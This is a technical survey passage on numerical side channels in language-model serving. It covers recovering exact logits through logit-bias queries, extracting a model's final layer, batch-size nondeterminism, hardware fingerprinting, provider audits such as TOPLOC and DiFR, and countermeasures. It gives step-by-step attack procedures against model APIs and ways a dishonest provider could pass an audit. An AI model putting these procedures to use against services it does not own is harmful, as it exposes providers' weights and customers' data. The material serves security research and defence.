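Probabilities don't reveal a logit's actual value, because adding the same amount s to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of softmax by e^s. Chen and Gong use the term "common additive component" for the part of the logits that cancels, which they define as the logits' mean. For example, the logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give the same probabilities, but their means are 29 and 28.875.

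The differences between logits are much easier to obtain. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered them from services that returned log probabilities for the top five tokens. They added a large bias B to token i to bring it into the top five alongside a reference token R. If y_R and y_i are the two log probabilities that the service returns, the difference between the original logits q_R and q_i is

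q_R − q_i = y_R − y_i + B

Repeating this for every token gives all the logits relative to R. The attack also works without log probabilities, because the observer can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The best version of this second method recovered 18 bits of each relative logit with an average of 3.7 queries.

Carlini and colleagues used relative logits to copy a model's last layer, which multiplies a list of internal values by a large matrix to produce the logits. The number of internal values, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits for different prompts are combinations of a limited number of patterns. Counting the patterns reveals the width, and the patterns reveal the matrix up to a change of coordinates. The researchers spent less than $20 to extract the matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirm their widths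 of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The component common to all the logits remained unknown. A service with greedy decoding picks the token i with the largest q_i + b_i, where q_i is the token's logit and b_i is its bias. If these sums are exact, adding the same number s to every logit doesn't change which sum is largest, so no number of queries could reveal s.

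### Two sets of logits, two winners

Rounding makes the comparisons depend on the common component. In Chen and Gong's example, the observer gives the first token a bias of 2 and the second a bias of 4 + 3·2^−21, which is about 4.0000014. The software adds the biases in binary32, where the spacing between representable numbers is 2^−19 just below 32 and 2^−18 just above it.

| Original logits | First token after the bias | Second token, exact sum | Second token, rounded | Winner |
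|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 28) | 32 | 32 + 3·2^−21 | 32 | First, if it wins ties |
| (29.875, 27.875) | 31.875 | 31.875 + 3·2^−21 | 31.875 + 2^−19 | Second |

In exact arithmetic, the second token would lead by 3·2^−21 in both cases. Above 32, this lead is three eighths of the spacing between representable numbers, so it rounds to zero, leaving a tie. Below 32, it is three quarters of the spacing, so it rounds up to a full step. One query can therefore distinguish two sets of logits that give identical probabilities.

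### Recovering the exact logits

To recover the actual values, the observer first needs two tokens to compare. A query without biases returns the leading token, and a second query that suppresses it returns a rival. The recovery then has three stages, which are easiest to follow for logits between 16 and 32, where the step between representable values is 2^−19.

In the first stage, the observer finds the gap between the two logits by using binary search to find the smallest bias that lets the rival token win. This takes at most 23 queries and leaves two possible gaps, one step apart, because the observer doesn't yet know which token wins a tie. The observer then uses three more queries to determine which gap is correct.

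The observer knows the gap and can therefore choose biases that make the two sums equal. Suppose the leading token's true logit is a and the observer guesses p. Adding 32 − p to the leader's logit, and 32 − p plus the gap to the rival's, brings both sums to 32 + (a − p). The observer then adds one extra step to the token that loses ties. If the guess is too high, the sums are below 32, so the extra step survives rounding and that token wins. If the guess is correct or too low, the sums are at or above 32, where neighbouring numbers are two steps apart, and the outcome depends on how far above 32 the sums are.

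| Exact sums, in steps above 32 | Rounded sum without the extra step | Rounded sum with the extra step | Does the extra step decide the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | No |

This pattern repeats every four steps and comes from the rule for halfway cases, which rounds 1 down to 0 and 3 up to 4. In the second stage, the observer uses at most three queries to find where a falls in the pattern.

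The third stage tests only guesses that differ from a by a multiple of four steps. The extra step then decides the winner exactly when the guess is too high, so the observer can again halve the range with each query and needs at most 21 queries. The maximum is therefore 23 + 3 + 3 + 21 = 50 queries, or 52 including the two that select the tokens. Chen and Gong prove that no method based on such two-way answers can always succeed with fewer than 46 queries after the tokens are selected.

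Negative logits need a slightly different procedure, which takes at most 47 queries after the selection. If the model stores its logits in the coarser BF16 format but the software adds the biases in binary32, there are far fewer candidates, so 15 queries are enough.

### How often the recovery worked

Chen and Gong tested 11 open models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters on 64 inputs each. They also ran Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-360M on their own servers with vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They counted a recovery as exact only if both logits matched in every bit and the observer correctly determined which token wins ties.

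| Test | Ranges searched | Exact recoveries | Wrong answers | Average calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models | One, calibrated in advance | 504 of 704 | 103 | 47 |
| 11 models, simulated from saved logits | 34, with up to eight pairs of tokens | 632 of 704 | 0 | – |
| Three serving systems, both models | One, calibrated in advance | 301 of 384 | 83 | 51 |
| Three serving systems, Qwen3 only | Two, with up to eight pairs of tokens | 384 of 384 | 0 | 118.5 |

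The method requires knowing which powers of two the logits lie between. In the 704 cases with one calibrated range, it succeeded on every input whose logits were inside the range. Of the 200 inputs whose logits were outside it, the method got 103 wrong and could not resolve 97. The wrong answers were often plausible, with the correct gap between the two logits but both shifted towards the edge of the range.

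The adaptive search avoids such mistakes by trying several ranges and accepting a result only if it explains all the service's answers. If necessary, it switches to another pair of tokens. On the serving systems, it recovered the hidden number in all 384 cases. This is slightly less impressive because Chen and Gong had developed the search on the inputs used in half of those cases, but the other 192 used new inputs.

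A limit on the size of the bias can protect some models. The 72 failures in the simulation came from two models for which a bias of 100 was too small to reach a suitable power of two. Raising the limit to 160 for one model and 256 for the other let the search succeed in these cases too. OpenAI's interface allowed biases from −100 to 100 when Carlini and colleagues studied it.

### What the extra number is worth

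The common component has no effect on the probabilities, so a thief who only wants to copy a model's behaviour doesn't need it. It matters more to one who wants the actual weights. The last layer has one row of weights per token, and adding the same list of numbers to every row shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. The thief therefore can't work out this list from relative logits alone, but can do so with the common components of enough inputs.

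Chen and Gong demonstrated this on TinyStories-260K, a model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. They recovered the complete last layer, up to a change of coordinates, from token choices alone, with a relative error of at most 0.000004. This took between 1.4 and 2.7 million token choices. Only 1.8% of them were used to recover the common component, and the rest were used for the relative logits.

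The number of token choices needed to find the relative logits grows with both the vocabulary and the width. The demonstration took about 27 token choices per relative logit. At that rate, a model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, like the smallest of the first LLaMA models, would take about 3.6 billion. The method by Carlini and colleagues could reduce this to roughly 500 million. Even then, the attacker would have only one layer, for which Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use.

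An exact logit could be more useful as a fingerprint, because its last bits depend on the hardware and software. These are much easier to identify from returned probabilities than from text. If a service hides its log probabilities but accepts biases, an observer might use the biases to recover those bits and compare them with reference systems, though Chen and Gong didn't test this.

### Obstacles on a live service

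The calibration in the experiments used the true logits of eight other inputs, which an outsider attacking a closed model would not have. The outsider could search all 34 ranges instead, but this takes many calls. For one model, GPT-Neo, the full search recovered all 64 inputs with an average of 2,428 calls per input.

The logits also have to stay the same throughout the search. Chen and Gong ran two small models on a CPU with batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The chosen token never changed, but the logits moved by up to five binary32 steps. The recovery returned correct values for all 16 inputs at both batch sizes tested, 1 and 4, but for 15 of them the correct values differed between the two sizes. If the batch size changes between queries, as it can on a busy server, the observer would be combining answers about different logit values. For BF16 logits between 16 and 32, the smallest possible change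 is 0.125, or 65,536 binary32 steps.

Repeating each query helps only against random errors. When Chen and Gong reversed 10% of the answers at random, the recovery succeeded in 17 of 2,520 simulated attempts with one answer per query and in 2,411 with a majority vote over nine answers. But if the logits themselves have changed, the vote gives the new value instead of the old one.

Whether the attack works also depends on the precision of the biases. Chen and Gong showed that if the software rounds every bias to BF16 before adding it in binary32, no choice of biases can distinguish the logits (30, 28) from (29.875, 27.875). An outsider usually can't see how a service rounds biases or in what order it processes the logits. Chen and Gong did not test any commercial services, so it is unclear how many are vulnerable.

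### Why the order of subtraction matters

A provider can close this channel by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. The logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) then both become (0, −2), so an attacker can't tell them apart with any choice of biases.

Most software already subtracts the maximum when it computes softmax, to keep the exponentials from overflowing, but doing this after adding the biases is too late because the subtraction preserves the difference that rounding created. In the example, the first pair has become a tie at 32, which turns into (0, 0). The second pair has become 31.875 and 31.875 + 2^−19, which turns into (−2^−19, 0).

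Chen and Gong confirmed this with sets of logits that differed only by a common shift. In 38,968 comparisons, the original software chose different tokens 2,578 times. Subtracting the maximum before the bias reduced this to zero, but subtracting it afterwards had no effect.

The change hardly affects ordinary use. It altered none of the greedy choices in 9,216 tests with random biases. Among 3,168 biases chosen to give two tokens almost equal logits, it altered 369 choices, all of which had been ties after rounding. Developers do have to be careful with repetition penalties, because subtracting the maximum first can change the effect of those that depend on the absolute size of the logits.

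This defence protects only the common component. Biases still reveal the differences between logits, so the attack by Carlini and colleagues would work as before. They suggest that providers refuse requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive.

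## When the signal survives noise, batching and countermeasures

Most of the attacks described so far ran on computers that the researchers controlled. On a live service, the hardware still determines the rounding, many providers return the kinds of output that the attacks use, and an observer can rent common GPUs to build references for open models. But the rounding deviation is harder to distinguish from unrelated variation, which comes from other customers' requests, a mixture of machines and random sampling.

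### Varying answers from a live endpoint

Foerster and colleagues used OpenRouter to send the prompt "Hello my name is" 20 times at temperature zero to a Llama model hosted by Crusoe, and recorded the log probabilities of the first three output tokens. The values varied between identical requests.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that the variation may have arisen because the requests reached different hardware or software, or because the provider added its own sampling steps despite the temperature setting. Extra sampling steps can't easily explain variation at the first token, because sampling normally happens after the model computes its probabilities. They could affect later tokens, since a different first token changes the model's input. Foerster and colleagues don't mention batch size, which is at least as likely a cause, because it can change the computed probabilities even if the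 same GPU answers every request.

Twenty requests are enough to show that this endpoint's values vary, but not why or how common this is elsewhere. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare quiet and busy hours, for example, or check whether the values fall into a few clusters, as they might with two types of GPU. Whatever the cause, the variation is a problem for the attack that recovers another customer's text, because that attack accepts a candidate token only if the log probability matches to within 0.000001, and the values for identical requests to this endpoint probably differ by much more.

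An observer can work around such noise by comparing averages, as Chauvin and colleagues do in their monitoring. In their laboratory tests, each batch mixed 16 test prompts with 48 unrelated ones. Ten responses from each version of a model were enough for a comparison.

Averaging n independent responses divides the noise by the square root of n, so 100 responses reduce it to a tenth. This works for a secret that stays the same, such as the type of GPU. But another customer's token shares a batch with the observer's token only once, so the observer gets a single noisy measurement. Noise therefore protects customers' text much better than it protects the provider's choice of hardware. Averaging also can't remove a systematic difference. If the observer built the references on an idle server and the target is always busy, the averages will differ from the references however many responses the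 observer collects.

### Why batch size changes the numbers

Horace He of Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores finish is rarely why a language model's outputs vary, though people often blame it. Repeating the same BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. Some kernels do add results in the order the cores finish, as Cankaya found for some quantized models, but a typical language model does not need them to generate text.

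A server's answers to the same request can vary because the number of other users changes from moment to moment, which changes the batch size, and the order in which kernels add numbers depends on the batch size. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same answers.

With a large batch, a matrix multiplication has enough outputs for every core to take a block of them and calculate each sum from start to finish. With a small batch, there are too few blocks to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add their partial results, which can change the rounding. It may also switch to a smaller matrix instruction or stop using the matrix units.

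He demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference came entirely from the order of addition, and it was so large because each sum has 4,096 terms of up to a million that mostly cancel.

To measure the effect on text, Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

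The long agreement at the beginning matters to an observer because batch noise would not have changed a one-word answer to this prompt. Prompts an attacker chooses for their near-ties are more sensitive to batch size, but also to the hardware.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use one configuration for all sizes. The version by He was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and the gap was larger for very small batches.

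Attention is harder because the kernel must combine information from all the earlier tokens in a text and often has to split this work among cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might give four cores 250 tokens each, but it would split them into a different number of parts if the number of requests changed. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, it always forms three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232.

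With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that an operator can switch on with one setting. SGLang's developers ran each of several tests 50 times on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and counted the distinct outputs.

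| Attention backend | Distinct outputs, same prompt in batches of varying size | Most distinct outputs, prompts cut from one long text | Distinct outputs in deterministic mode | Extra time in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 4 | 18 | 1 | 24–46% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 27–36% |
| Triton | 3 | 13 | 1 | 45–55% |

The average slowdown for the first two backends was 34%. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments, so commercial services probably had little reason to turn it on. At the time, it supported only dense models (those without expert layers) and guaranteed determinism only if the operator split the model across at most two GPUs. vLLM has since added a batch-invariant mode too.

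### What the batch size reveals about other users

If the batch size changes the output, the output contains information about the batch size. He stresses that this doesn't mean requests leak information to one another. In a dense model without shared scales, other requests affect the order of addition only through their number and length, not their content.

The length of one prompt can affect the rounding in the answer to another, because servers process long prompts in chunks. In an example from LMSYS, two 6,000-token prompts arrive together and the chunk limit is 8,192 tokens. The first chunk takes all of prompt A and the first 2,192 tokens of prompt B. If A had only 5,000 tokens, the cut in B would come after 3,192 tokens. The position of the cut can change how the numbers for B are added up, and therefore how they are rounded. SGLang's deterministic mode prevents this by cutting prompts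 only at multiples of a fixed size.

An observer might therefore learn how busy a server is, which could interest a competitor, and perhaps how long another customer's prompt was. *Beyond Reproducibility* raised this possibility but did not demonstrate an attack.

The best evidence that exact logits could reveal the batch size comes from Chen and Gong, who recovered logits at two batch sizes. Repeated runs at the same size always matched, and the logits differed between sizes on 15 of 16 inputs. Someone with reference logits for both sizes could therefore have told the sizes apart on those 15 inputs. But Chen and Gong kept the batch size fixed throughout each recovery, which an outsider can't do.

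Output text alone probably reveals little about the server's load. Wimbauer and colleagues could identify the GPU running Qwen2.5-7B almost every time, even at an unfamiliar batch size, so the GPU evidently affected those answers more than the batch size did.

Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception to the rule that only sizes matter. In these models, a router sends each token to particular experts based on the token's content. If the order of addition depends on how many tokens an expert receives, it also depends indirectly on what other customers wrote. A single count would reveal very little about a text, but counts from many layers and experts might together reveal more. This is only a conjecture, and whether it applies would depend on how the kernels are written.

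### Whether determinism improves privacy

The argument for determinism as a privacy measure is that if a customer's output never depends on the rest of the batch, it can't reveal anything about the other customers in it. Batch invariance therefore rules out shared scales, any dependence on load, and expert routing in which one customer's tokens displace another's.

The argument requires full batch invariance, however. A server could also make its sums repeatable by padding every batch to the same size. But if it still computed one quantization scale for the whole batch, each customer's data would still affect other customers' outputs, and the attacker would have less noise to deal with, making the server less private.

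To verify that no information passes between customers, a provider should compare the logits bit for bit while varying the content of the other requests. A determinism test that sends many copies of one prompt could miss a leak through a shared scale, because identical copies leave the scale unchanged. LMSYS also mixed different prompts in one batch, which is a better test, but it compared the generated texts, which often stay the same when the probabilities change slightly.

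But batch invariance makes several other attacks easier by removing noise. An attacker using border images now needs a separate set for each common batch size, whereas with batch invariance one set would work at every size. Chen and Gong's search for a hidden logit could run on a busy server without the logit changing halfway through. Wimbauer and colleagues' GPU classifier was wrong in almost a third of cases for Qwen3-4B at the unfamiliar batch size, and most of these errors would probably disappear. Only the low-effort search for prompts with tied answers would become less effective, because it relies on the service's own variation.

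The seed setting in SGLang's deterministic mode could help an attacker even more. It lets the user choose the random numbers used for sampling, so the same request gives the same answer at any temperature. An attacker who can choose the seed on both the target and reference systems could remove most of the sampling noise that hampers fingerprinting from text, if both systems generate random numbers the same way.

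Batch invariance seems good for privacy on balance, because the noise it removes provided little protection. An unfamiliar batch size did little to stop Wimbauer and colleagues from identifying the inference engine. Keeping customers' text confidential also matters more than concealing the provider's hardware. But per-token scales already prevent the known numerical leak of text with almost no overhead, so privacy alone hardly justifies running a service a third slower.

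The hardware remains identifiable in any case, since batch invariance doesn't make different machines agree.

### Checking a provider despite the deviations

Unlike attackers, auditors have to ignore harmless deviations when they check whether a provider ran the promised model. They usually run the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model, which is several times faster than generating the text because the copy can process all the tokens at once. But processing them together changes the order of addition, so an honest provider's numbers may differ from the auditor's even on the same type of GPU.

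Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, deal with this by comparing only large numbers. Small activations are often the result of large numbers that almost cancel, which makes them very sensitive to rounding. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. The method stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The auditor recalculates the activations and applies three limits, which for BF16 are:

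- at most 38 of the 128 numbers may have a different exponent
- the fractions of the others, which range from 0 to 127, may differ by at most 10 on average
- the median difference between these fractions may be at most 8

Honest runs stayed within these limits in every test, across three models, two types of GPU and three attention implementations. When the provider and the auditor each used one A100, up to 16 exponents differed, and the highest number in any honest run was 28. Secretly changing the prompt made at least 67 exponents differ, even when the change only added a short instruction to praise tacos. Using a different model made at least 125 differ.

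Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no missed cases, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they chose the limits after looking at the errors in some of the same experiments. The gap between 28 and 67 is more convincing, since it leaves room for somewhat larger deviations from honest providers. The gap is much smaller between FP8 and BF16, and Ong and colleagues think the method may distinguish these formats reliably only if the auditor uses the same hardware and attention code as the provider.

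The method also can't prove where the text came from. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run it through the promised one to produce valid activations. A malicious customer could also make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors.

*DiFR* checks the choice of tokens instead. Many inference engines sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, the random numbers are the same on both sides, and the provider should almost always arrive at the same token. When it does not, the method measures how far the provider's token c fell behind the auditor's token v:

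score = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c)

Here z is a token's logit, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time between honest machines. A rounding error can reverse only a near-tie, so it usually produces a small score. The auditor caps extreme scores and averages the scores over many tokens.

The method must be calibrated on honest runs to determine how large the average may be. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 set-ups. The figures are AUC values calculated only for thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches, where 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

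| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache stored in FP8 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The average score never revealed the change in temperature, because the change affected the score less than differences between honest machines did. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens. Widening the tolerance to accept more kinds of hardware also lets more kinds of cheating pass.

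Different software can cause larger deviations than different hardware. The same unquantized model had an average score of 0.06 when run in Hugging Face's inference library, higher than the 4-bit version's 0.05 in vLLM. However, the 4-bit version was about five times as likely to choose tokens that the auditor's sampling rules excluded. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis and argue that customers have to decide for themselves whether to accept deviations of this size.

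They also tested five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. At temperature zero, the formula doesn't depend on the random numbers, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. With about 500,000 tokens from each provider, Groq's score was close to that of the BF16 reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, not that the provider is saving money. A low score isn't conclusive either, since a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

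Batch invariance would help auditors and attackers for the same reason. With He's attention kernel, a token gets the same result whether the server generates it or reads it as part of a longer text. An auditor with the same GPU type and software could therefore require results to match bit for bit, with no tolerance. *DiFR* makes the same point but predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary because providers use many kinds of hardware and their own custom kernels.

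### Comparing the countermeasures

A countermeasure works by removing at least one of the four conditions for a leak. It can stop the deviation from depending on the secret, keep the deviation out of the visible output, deny the observer a reference to compare it with, or mask it with noise.

Rounding the returned log probabilities hides deviations only if the rounding is coarse enough. If a deviation is smaller than the rounding step, the chance that it changes the rounded value is roughly the deviation divided by the step. The remaining GPU differences under ReproFuse were about 0.000008 nats, so they would still change about 8% of values rounded to four decimal places. An ordinary BF16 difference of 0.063 nats would change about 63% of values rounded to one decimal place and 6% of those rounded to whole numbers, so an observer with a few hundred values would still notice it.

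Noise has a similar weakness, because an observer can average it out over repeated requests. The keyed noise that Möller and colleagues proposed for images withstands repetition, but an observer can still average it out over different prompts. With either kind of noise, auditors must allow larger deviations, so a provider that uses it to hide its hardware makes its honesty harder to check.

| Countermeasure | Condition it removes or weakens | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
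|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token or static scales | Dependence on other users' data | Almost none for per-token scales; static scales can reduce accuracy | Hardware, software and load |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Dependence on everything else in the batch | About a third more time in SGLang in 2025 | Hardware and software, with less noise than before |
| Subtracting the largest logit before adding biases | Dependence on the logits' common component | Changes some near-ties and can affect repetition penalties | Differences between logits |
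| The same order of addition on every GPU | Dependence on the hardware | Gives up the GPU's fast matrix units | Any step that still uses standard software |
| Calculating in FP32 | Visibility in the text | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | Log probabilities |
| Rounding or withholding log probabilities | Visibility in the returned numbers | Customers lose data that they could use for monitoring | The text |
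| Keeping the model, hardware or software private | Availability of a reference | Customers can't verify what they pay for | Changes over time |
| Adding noise to inputs, weights or outputs | Distinguishability from other variation | Some changed answers, and less reliable audits | Secrets that stay the same over many requests |
| Rate limits | Distinguishability, by limiting averaging | Restrict genuine heavy users | Attacks that need few requests or use several accounts |
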